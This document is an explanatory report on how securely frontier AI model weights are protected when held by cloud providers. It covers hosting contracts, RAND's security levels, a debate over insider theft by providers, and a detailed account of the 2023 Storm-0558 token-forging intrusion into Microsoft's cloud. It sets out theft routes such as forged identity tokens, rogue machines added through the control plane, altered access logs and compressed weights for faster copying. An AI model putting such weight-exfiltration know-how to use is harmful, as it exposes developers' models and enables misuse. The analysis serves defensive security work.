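# Cloud providers' security records as evidence about the protection of frontier AI model weights

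## Where frontier weights are held and who controls the machines

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models keep many copies of their weights on machines owned by others, usually cloud providers, which rent out computing on their own hardware. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Each has a public record of break-ins or security flaws. These records are only indirect evidence about the safety of the weights, because no publicly known incident involved the theft of frontier weights through a cloud provider.

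### Why a copy is enough

A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers that fill it in. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of data until the outputs are good. After that, answering a question takes only the architecture, the weights and some chips to run them on.

Training a frontier model costs far more than running a stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen copy would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long). A thief would also need the model's architecture, but many more employees know it than work with the weights, an engineer can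 memorise it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. These prices are from 2024, but the large difference in cost remains.

A stolen copy runs without the developer's filters, usage monitoring or account bans, and nobody can recall it. RAND counted Meta's LLaMA in 2023 as a certain leak of a leading model and a Mistral model in 2024 as an arguable one. In both cases the copy seems to have come from someone the developer had given it to, with no cloud provider involved.

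RAND treats the size of model weights as a help to the defender, because transfers of several terabytes are easier to spot. But a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 27 minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the transfer takes under three minutes. The defence therefore depends on someone watching the traffic who can tell theft from constant routine copying.

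### Where the copies sit

During training, the cluster of machines saves a full copy of the model at intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Those copies go into bulk storage, along with finished models and unreleased versions. To serve users, the developer or its host loads the weights into the memory of many groups of chips, often in several countries.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses most of its computing for work that is less visible than serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use, which is where unreleased models would be. Anthropic treats its computing as one pool for all workloads. According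 to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it also wrote its own software layer to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. An outsider cannot tell from a supplier's contract whether that supplier holds a released model, an unreleased one or neither.

Public evidence about where models are served comes mostly from product listings. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (the RSP is Anthropic's safety policy), Habryka (2025) noted that customers can call Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, each a group of data centres in one area. He inferred that the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres at both companies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extends its protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds. He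 would not discuss particular partners, but his answer is consistent with Habryka's inference.

But a listing doesn't prove that a model runs on the cloud company's machines, because the company can sell a model that runs elsewhere. Microsoft (2025) announced three Claude models in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, on 18 November 2025, with connection points in two US regions. Habryka drew the same inference about Microsoft that day. However, Anthropic's documentation at the time described those models as running on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Microsoft handling access and billing.

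### Which companies host which developers

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (26 October 2026), the registration document for its share sale, is probably the fullest public account of a frontier developer's suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported that Anthropic trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centres and on its chips, that Google supplies chips of its own design, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell access to the model. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) also listed two smaller infrastructure companies, Nscale and Lambda, as suppliers. Another supplier is SpaceX's AI arm, formerly the separate company xAI, which makes the competing Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quoted the terms of that deal. TNOnline's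 *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* compared the first filing with the version of 10 November and found that Anthropic's minimum commitments to Microsoft and Google had increased.

OpenAI has disclosed its arrangements piecemeal. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle on 4.5 gigawatts of further data-centre capacity, and said that early training and serving work was already running on Oracle's machines in Abilene, Texas. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In September 2026 it announced that customers could reach its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, through its own interface, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Bedrock, Amazon's model catalogue.

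| Developer | Host | What the host does | Terms and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Trains and runs Claude; resells it through Bedrock | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Google | Supplies its own chips; resells Claude | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Resells Claude since November 2025; supplies computing | At least $47.2 billion, filing of 10 November 2026 |
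| Anthropic | SpaceX | Rents out Nvidia chips that it owns | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Anthropic | Nscale; Lambda | Contracted capacity; which models will run there is not public | $44.6 billion to 2033; $41.3 billion to 2034 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft; Amazon | Offer GPT-6 Astra to their cloud customers | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Runs data centres for training and serving | July 2025 |
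| Google | Itself | Trains and serves Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres | Long-standing |
| Meta | Itself, plus rented capacity | Runs its own data centres; also rents from CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing | CoreWeave contract of September 2025 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Itself | Runs the Colossus sites around Memphis | Since 2024 |

Unusually, Google's record as a cloud provider is evidence about the protection of both its own model weights and Anthropic's, although Google may well guard Gemini differently from a customer's data.

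The contracts limit what a developer could do about a host it no longer trusted. Infobae reported that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and that it can cancel only for a serious breach by the provider. Anthropic could presumably move its weights off a provider's machines after a bad security report, but it would still have to pay. The SpaceX contract allows termination on 90 days' notice from March 2027. The list of hosts could also change. Either side may now cancel a $34.9 billion contract that makes up most of the Lambda sum, because Lambda did not secure a site in time, and about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits.

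According to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from the hyperscalers, which increasingly regard it as a competitor, and it now also leases its own data centres and works with third-party operators. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the site, power and day-to-day operation. This reduces Anthropic's dependence on rivals but increases the number of companies whose staff and networks are close to the weights. In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Sara Ann Brackett warned that scarce computing may lead organisations to put speed of access ahead of security, and that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the hyperscalers' mature security operations. Her warning was general, and she cited no failure at Nscale or Lambda to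 support it.

### Hosting the weights and having rights to them

A company that only hosts weights has no legitimate reason to read them, and an employee of the host who copied them would be breaking the contract. Amazon and Google appear to be hosts of this kind for Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its filing that they are also its investors, distributors and competitors. Amazon's stake is roughly 9%, but a shareholding of that kind does not by itself give the holder a right to the weights.

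Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The announcement set a shorter limit for confidential research methods, but that limit does not cover model weights. Microsoft can therefore use the weights in its own products, and its engineers have legitimate reasons to handle them. The same terms kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure, but GPT-6 Astra became available on Bedrock in 2026, so at least that part has changed. The licence may have changed too.

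A cloud host's licence to the weights affects security because it determines who may open the files. If the host has no rights to them, any read by its staff is suspicious. A host with a licence may keep separate copies in its own engineering systems, under its own access lists, and the developer has much less control over those copies.

### What happens when someone uses a cloud-hosted model

When a company uses a frontier model through a large cloud provider's catalogue, most of the work involving the weights happens before the company sends its first request.

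1. The developer delivers the weights, and the provider's storage service keeps them encrypted under a key from the provider's key-management service.
2. The control plane, which is the provider's management layer for creating and changing machines and granting access to them, starts a host machine with suitable chips and attaches an identity to it.
3. The identity system, which establishes who a user or program is and what it may do, issues that machine a token. A token is a digital pass that other services accept as proof of identity. The identity system signs each token with a secret signing key, and anyone who obtains that key can forge tokens.
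4. The storage and key services check the token and release the weights. On most current systems the weights then sit unencrypted in the memory of the host's chips. (Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated during use, aims to close this gap.)
5. The customer's program sends a question to a gateway, the public entry point, together with its own token or access key.
6. The identity system confirms that this customer may use the model, and the gateway passes the question to a host that has the weights loaded.
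7. The host runs the calculation and returns the text, and a logging service records the call.

The weights are copied in steps 1 to 4, and the provider's automation repeats steps 2 to 4 whenever demand requires another machine. If an attacker had a valid token for the right identity, their requests to the storage service would look like those of a new host starting up. The weights do not move in steps 5 to 7, where the customer receives text and cannot reach the files unless the software has a flaw.

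### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. Amazon describes its own job as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. The provider must keep each customer's account and environment, called a tenant, separate from the others. Customers must configure their own tenants securely, for instance by limiting who can read a storage folder. The division of duties depends on whether the developer rents bare machines or gives its model to the provider to sell.

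| Component | Developer rents machines | Provider sells the model as a managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, software that divides a machine among tenants | Provider | Provider |
| Identity system, control plane, storage and key services | Provider | Provider |
| Permissions on the stored weights | Developer | Provider |
| Operating system and model-serving software | Developer | Provider, partly with the developer's code |
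| Logs of access to the weights | Developer sees those of its own tenant | Provider |

Amazon's documentation for Bedrock describes accounts, one per model developer in each region, that an Amazon team owns and operates. Amazon copies the developer's software into these accounts, which the developer cannot access. Amazon therefore has more control over a model in Bedrock than over the same model on machines that the developer rents from Amazon and manages itself.

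In both arrangements the provider runs the top two rows, and the developer has few ways to check them. For example, the developer would need to check that an intruder on the provider's corporate network, where staff read email and write code, cannot reach the production network, which runs customers' workloads. Yet cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws that they can fix without customers doing anything, as Brackett pointed out. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish entries in the standard public catalogue, but only for critical flaws, and the providers themselves judge which flaws are critical. A developer can inspect its own permissions, but for the identity system beneath them it relies on the provider's statements, outside audits and whatever incidents become public.

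### RAND's five security levels

RAND also created the scale that people in this field usually use to discuss weight security. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by people, time, money and existing access. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the one a system needs to withstand the corresponding class. The sizes below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

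| Level | Attacker class | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack tools |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure or existing access to the target |
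| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades |

RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights to decide which defences belong at which level. With the experts' help, it scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. A defence against a method first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Eight of the methods are open only to the two strongest of the five classes. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and much less about the strongest, so the judgements behind the upper levels of the scale are less certain.

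RAND wrote its measures for AI developers and treated cloud providers mainly as suppliers. Its list of routes to the weights includes two through the supply chain, "services and equipment the organization uses" and vendors with access to information. The list also includes extra, less well guarded copies of sensitive data. RAND's advice still applies to hosting. It recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using confidential computing and interfaces that let programs use the weights but not copy them out.

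The hosting arrangements in the table make the first of these harder. A developer that serves customers from many data centres, under contracts with half a dozen companies, has more places to watch each year. RAND anticipated part of this difficulty, noting that commercial models must be available online at all times, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. Copy-resistant interfaces fit cloud hosting better, since most uses of a model never need to read the whole file. They restrain the developer's own staff and programs well, but they may not restrain the provider's administrators, because the provider runs the layer underneath in both arrangements described above.

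## The argument that weights are only as safe as the cloud provider

A developer's defences may be no stronger than its cloud provider's, because the provider runs the layer underneath them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that an AI company's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, used this claim to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, which led to a dispute over whether a provider's staff count as insiders. The claim can be tested without settling that dispute.

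The cloud provider's security sets an upper limit on how safe the weights are, and a careless developer can fall well below it. In the talk *Security*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though increasingly they will stay inside data centres. Someone who steals such a laptop doesn't need to breach the cloud provider. The limit also depends on who is attacking. The same data centre may stop a criminal gang but offer no protection against an order from the provider's own chief executive.

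The argument has three premises:

1. Usable weights are present on the provider's machines.
2. Whoever controls the provider's systems can read the weights or grant someone else access to them.
3. The developer cannot fully prevent or detect this.

If all three are true, anyone who can take control of the provider can take the weights, however good the developer's own security is.

### Are usable weights on the provider's machines?

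A thief can use stolen weights if they are unencrypted or if the thief also gets the key. The premise therefore holds for ordinary serving, where the weights sit unencrypted in the chips' memory, and for training on rented machines. But if a developer stores an encrypted backup with a provider and keeps the only key in its own facilities, the provider cannot use the backup. Confidential computing aims to extend that protection to weights in use.

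The premise also fails if the model runs outside the provider's data centres. In a postscript, Habryka guessed that Anthropic's deal with Microsoft had made its position much worse, because his understanding was that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's. He stressed that he was not confident, and he gave no evidence for the ranking. But if the models covered by the deal ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, as its documentation indicated, a break-in at a Microsoft data centre would not have reached the weights.

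A developer might instead give each host only part of a model, but this protects less than it seems to. RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many large models consist of blocks that handle different inputs. It also noted that models still perform decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits. A thief could therefore shrink the 2-terabyte model described earlier to about half a terabyte before copying it out.

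### Does control of the provider's systems give access to the weights?

Habryka argued that if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a team to steal Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold them. He said the team could alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model started up on a machine of its choosing. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights from that machine without much difficulty.

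RAND's report supports part of this argument. It found that physical access to a system usually leads to meaningful access to the data on it. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because an attacker can plant a device or program that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the data. But Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied to Habryka that people who can log in to the same machines, but have no authorised access to the weights, would probably find it quite difficult to get them out. Neither man was confident, and neither pointed to a test. Amazon says its current servers give its staff no login that reaches customer data. If that is right, a thief inside Amazon would have to attack the hardware or change the system.

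The phrase "controls the provider's systems" also covers very different degrees of control. A provider's leadership controls everything, in principle. An outside intruder usually starts with much less, such as an employee's mailbox or one engineer's account, and must still reach the production network and then whatever grants access to one customer's storage or machines. Habryka's argument is strongest when the attacker has full control, but the public record is mostly about outsiders with partial control. A break-in at a provider therefore does not by itself show that the intruder could have reached the weights.

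How much protection partial control gives depends on how many defences rely on the same system. RAND's scale calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If two independent layers each fail one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. In a cloud, the permission on a storage folder and the permission to use the encryption key are not independent layers if the provider's identity system decides both. One forged token can then get past both, and the chance that both fail rises to about one in ten.

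### Could the developer prevent a theft or notice it?

A developer would struggle to detect misconduct by a dishonest provider. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had access to cameras, or to tamper-proof records of who had touched the machines. He argued that even with them, Anthropic could hardly confirm that the cameras covered the right machines or that the records were accurate. A developer is better placed against an outside intruder, because the provider also wants to catch the intruder and has far more logs than the developer does. The provider may still miss the intruder, though. RAND noted that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

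The premise would be false if the developer had an effective control that the provider could not switch off. For example, RAND described a server that holds the weights and can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out even the half-terabyte version would take more than 140 years. But if the provider's network equipment enforces the limit, someone who controls that equipment can lift it. RAND also suggested putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server as a decoy that raises an alarm when anyone opens it. Many experts consider decoys ineffective, and on rented storage the alarm depends on the provider's logging service.

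An alarm may also come too late, because a thief can copy the full weights in minutes and nobody can get the copy back. The risk of detection can still deter theft, at least by a company with a lot to lose. The technology founder Max Hodak told Habryka on Twitter that getting caught would cut Microsoft's market value by far more than it could gain, and that executives could go to prison. Habryka agreed that such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the following year.

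He also sketched a case where the theft would be profitable. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights made this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of being caught was under 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of being caught, the theft is profitable unless discovery would cost the company more than 30% of its value. At a 50% chance, a loss of 6% would deter it. The numbers are invented and leave out the risk of prison, which weighs heavily on the individuals who would have to give the order. But the example shows why a developer's ability to detect a theft makes one less likely, even if the developer could not stop a theft already under way.

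### Why several hosts add risk

Every copy of a model contains the same numbers, so a thief who fails at two hosts and succeeds at a third has everything. Suppose that the chance of theft in a given year is 2% at one host, 3% at another and 5% at a third, and that the three are independent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured rate. The weights stay safe only if all three hosts hold, so the chance of at least one theft is:

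1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 9.7%

That is almost twice the chance at the riskiest host alone. If the yearly chances stayed the same, the chance of at least one theft over three years would be about 26%. Dropping the safest host would reduce the yearly chance only to about 8%, while dropping the riskiest would reduce it to 4.9%. A developer that wants fewer hosts therefore reduces its risk most by leaving the riskiest one, though that may also be the one with spare chips.

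Cloud providers are not independent of one another, because they use some of the same software. In July 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs packaged in "containers" use Nvidia's chips. The flaw let a malicious program break out of its container. Brackett cited it in her Atlantic Council brief as a problem for customers on any cloud. She also pointed to research showing that cloud services built separately can have similar flaws, because they reuse the same open-source code or similar designs. Nobody systematically checks whether a flaw found at one provider also exists at the others.

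Shared flaws can raise or lower the total, depending on whether the estimate for each host already includes them. The table below uses the same three hosts, and two of its rows show the effect of a hypothetical shared flaw with a 1% yearly chance of leading to theft at all three.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| The hosts are independent | 9.7% |
| Each host's figure already includes the shared flaw | 7.9% |
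| The shared flaw comes on top of each host's figure | 10.6% |
| The safer hosts lose the weights only in years when the riskiest host does | 5% |

If the estimates of theft risk for each host are right, overlap between hosts lowers the total risk, because several thefts fall in the same year and one is enough to do the damage. But the estimates are probably wrong, because an estimate based on a provider's own past incidents is likely to leave out a flaw that nobody has found yet. The developer also cannot escape a shared flaw by moving the weights to another host.

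Using different chips reduces some of this overlap. A flaw in Nvidia's software should not affect copies of Claude that run on chips designed by Google or Amazon. But the developer's own software can restore the overlap. If one system distributes weights to every host, an intruder who takes over that system may not need to break into any provider.

### How a provider can raise security and still cap it

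Even if weights are only as safe as the cloud provider, a large provider may still protect them better than a young company could on its own. RAND noted that organisations gain a range of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers. It advised small and mid-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted security platforms, because home-made systems are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones. Standard cloud data centres also meet RAND's SL2 requirement for guarded buildings that only authorised people may enter.

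Suppose a young company runs its own machines, with a 12% yearly chance of theft through that infrastructure and a 6% chance through its staff and their accounts. If the two are independent, the total is 17.3%. Moving to a cloud provider with a 3% chance of theft through its infrastructure would cut the total to 8.8%. But even if the company then made its staff and accounts perfectly secure, the total would still be 3%. To reduce it further, the company would need a better provider or an arrangement under which one of the three premises no longer holds.

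RAND's advice changes as the attackers get stronger. At SL3, it recommends keeping cloud-hosted weights on a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as the separate cloud that Amazon runs for US government work, and on machines not shared with other organisations. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights must be as secure as the developer. At SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet its requirements for isolating the weights, though a more specialised service might. Cloud services have changed since RAND made these judgements in 2024, but the judgements suggest that the same provider could help a start-up reach SL2 and later prevent it from reaching SL4.

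The benefit is probably smaller with a newer AI cloud whose security operations are less mature. But a hyperscaler's size also creates a risk, because state hackers have reasons unrelated to AI to break into it and may come across the weights once inside.

### Three questions to ask about an incident

A provider's record consists of particular incidents, and each one bears on the weights to a different degree. Three questions help to sort them:

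- What did the attacker control?
- Could the same access reach a customer's weights?
- Would the customer or the provider have noticed?

Two invented incidents show how the answers can differ. In one, an intruder takes over the account of an engineer who maintains the system that starts new machines for models in a provider's catalogue. The intruder adds their own machine to the pool for a frontier model. They control a small part of the control plane, but that part gives machines their identities, so the new machine receives a valid token. The storage and key services then release the weights to it, as they would to any other host.

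Whether anyone would notice depends on the hosting arrangement. With a catalogue model, the provider holds the logs, so the developer would see nothing. The provider might notice that it was running one more machine than demand required, or that terabytes had left the pool, if it was watching for either. If the developer had rented the machines and managed them itself, it could see in its own logs that an unfamiliar machine had used its encryption key.

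In the other incident, hackers trick 3,000 of the provider's sales and support staff into giving up their passwords, then read their email for nine weeks before the provider notices. Some of the messages concern an AI developer's contract and its plans for new capacity. The hackers control only mailboxes on the corporate network, so they cannot reach the weights if the production network requires separate accounts and the stolen mail contains no working passwords or keys. The developer learns of the breach from a letter.

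The email theft would probably get more press coverage than the rogue machine, although it is much weaker evidence that the weights were at risk. It does show that the provider can be slow to spot an intruder, which would matter in a more serious break-in. The weights could also have been at risk if a support engineer had pasted an access key into an email, because the attackers might then have had a way into production.

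Public accounts of real incidents often leave out such details. Brackett noted that, unless a rule requires otherwise, companies can refuse to acknowledge an incident or communicate openly with customers, and she cited the conduct of Oracle, one of OpenAI's hosts, in 2025. When a provider has not said whether an intruder could have reached customers' data, the answer to the question about weights is "unknown", and treating it as "no" would make the provider's record look better than the evidence allows.

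## How the Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud worked

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group read the email of senior US officials by forging the tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepts as proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the intrusion, and probably the most detailed public account of a break-in at a hyperscaler. The Board was a panel of officials and private-sector experts that examined major cyber incidents for the US Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 20 organisations for the review, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

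Microsoft originally called the group Storm-0558 and has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The group has been active since about 2000. Google linked it to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Microsoft (2023) described it as technically adept and well informed about how its targets log activity and check identities. The group had usually used stolen login details to enter mailboxes in earlier operations, but did not need them in 2023.

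### The 2021 break-in through an acquired company

In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and other networking technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, whom the group targeted for that expertise. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing the compromise. The group captured one of the engineer's tokens and replayed it, presenting the genuine token as its own to log in to Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer.

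Between April and August 2021, the group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft judged that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure. The Board described no access to customers' workloads at this stage, but such documents could have helped the group decide what to steal next and where to look for it.

Microsoft thinks this break-in probably led to the theft of the signing key that Storm-0558 used in 2023. It has no direct evidence for the link, and infers it because it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its own network. This is weak support, since Microsoft also failed to notice the group in its customers' mailboxes two years later.

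### A signing key from 2016

Microsoft runs two identity systems. One handles consumers' personal accounts for services such as Outlook.com, and its design is more than 20 years old. The other, called Azure Active Directory in 2023 and now Entra ID, serves businesses and governments. Each system signs tokens with its own private keys and publishes the matching public keys, which applications use to check the signatures. Only a private key can produce a valid signature.

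Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. Microsoft had automated rotation for its business keys and intended to do the same for consumer keys, which staff still replaced by hand and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether to avoid another outage. It had no automatic alert for ageing keys, and its customers had no way of knowing that rotation had stopped.

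Microsoft had planned to retire one consumer key, dating from 2016, in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* identified the key from public records. Its certificate ran from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, so Microsoft's systems still accepted the key more than two years after the certificate expired. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys.

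### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the failure to a change in September 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys of its consumer and enterprise identity systems in one shared list. This helped developers whose applications served both kinds of customer. But an application that used the shared list had to check both that a token's signature was valid and that the key belonged to the system responsible for that user.

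Microsoft gave developers code that made only the first check and left them to add the second. When it moved its own mail systems to the shared list in 2022, the developers of those systems assumed that the code made both checks. From then on, a token signed with a consumer key could open a business mailbox.

If the group took the key during the 2021 break-in, it could not yet have used this flaw to open business mail. The 2022 mistake would then have made an old theft much more serious. A later change to a different part of the cloud can therefore invalidate a provider's correct assessment of what a stolen key can open. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered the flaw, but speculated to the Board that it did so by trial and error.

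Once the group had the key and knew about the flaw, reading someone's mail took four steps:

1. The group wrote a token that named the victim and signed it with the stolen key. It could do this on its own computers, so Microsoft's identity system had no record of issuing the token.
2. It presented the token to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email service, which accepted the signature.
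3. It exchanged the forged token for one that gave access to the mailbox. A second flaw let it renew this access by presenting a token it had already received.
4. Its scripts downloaded messages and attachments, and could send the requests through proxy servers to hide where they came from.

The forged token replaced the whole login, so a strong password or a second login factor would not have protected the victim.

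### The scale of the intrusion

The earliest access Microsoft identified was on 15 May 2023, but the intrusion may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the US. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. Victims outside the US included four government bodies and four educational institutions.

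The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Several of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

These numbers reflect the group's choices more than the limits of its access. According to the Board, the key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations. Microsoft believes that the group selected its targets carefully and weighed the value of the information against the risk of detection. A small number of victims is therefore poor evidence that an intruder had limited access.

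### How the State Department found it

The State Department noticed something odd in its mail systems on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access. The next day an analyst saw several alerts from a rule the department had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The department's rules compared the programs opening its mailboxes with those that normally did so. Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, and the new activity could have passed as normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

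The State Department's rule depended on MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. Customers could see this log only if they paid for a premium service, and few if any of the other victims had done so. Access alone was not enough, because the log is very large and few organisations analysed it in detail. The State Department wrote its rules after three years of dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later reproduced most of the attack and judged that the group could not have avoided leaving traces in the log.

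Microsoft took ten days to work out what was happening. It first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, probably from infected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that its identity system had not issued the tokens and that someone had signed them with a consumer key that should have been inactive. The next day it gave the incident its highest urgency rating.

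The key helped Microsoft find the victims. Microsoft explained that none of its systems signs business tokens with a consumer key, so its staff could search the logs for that signature and treat every match as hostile. The count of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts comes largely from that search. A thief with a current business key would probably have been harder to trace, because the forged tokens would have carried the same signature as genuine ones.

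The published dates for the fix differ slightly. The Board wrote that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before the discovery it described. Microsoft listed fixes from 26 June to 3 July, which is the more plausible order. Either way, the group soon turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests it had lost access.

Other victims struggled to find out what had happened to them. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim, and at first dated the access to 21 June. Logs that Microsoft later supplied showed that the access dated back to 6 June. Commerce could not check its own history, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium licence. Congressman Bacon first received an email asking him to change his password. He thought the email might be fraudulent, and learned of the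 intrusion from the FBI a month later.

### How the group got the key

Microsoft has not shown how Storm-0558 obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft told the Board that this work was still going on. A separate search for a malicious insider found no evidence of one.

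In September 2023 Microsoft proposed an explanation for the theft of the key. It said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. Crash dumps should not include keys, but a software error had let the key into this one. Staff had then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the compromised engineer's account could reach it. Microsoft had not kept logs long enough to show the theft itself, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

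This account connected the two break-ins, but Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and told the Board so in November 2023. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, more than six months after publication and after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would misjudge their own risk.

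In its correction, Microsoft kept a broader version of the theory. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of the secure signing environment, and that the group had then reached it through the engineer's account. Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises*, thought the crash dump story had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". The broader version also lacks direct evidence, but it does explain how a secret could have moved from the production network to the corporate one, where intruders are more common.

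Later statements left open how the group had obtained the key. According to *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls* (Miller, 2024), members of Congress stressed in June 2024 that neither the public nor the government knew. At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for all the Board's findings. That September, TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* still described the investigation as ongoing. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, mentioned the attack vectors "that we suspect the actor used". Microsoft does not appear to have published an explanation since.

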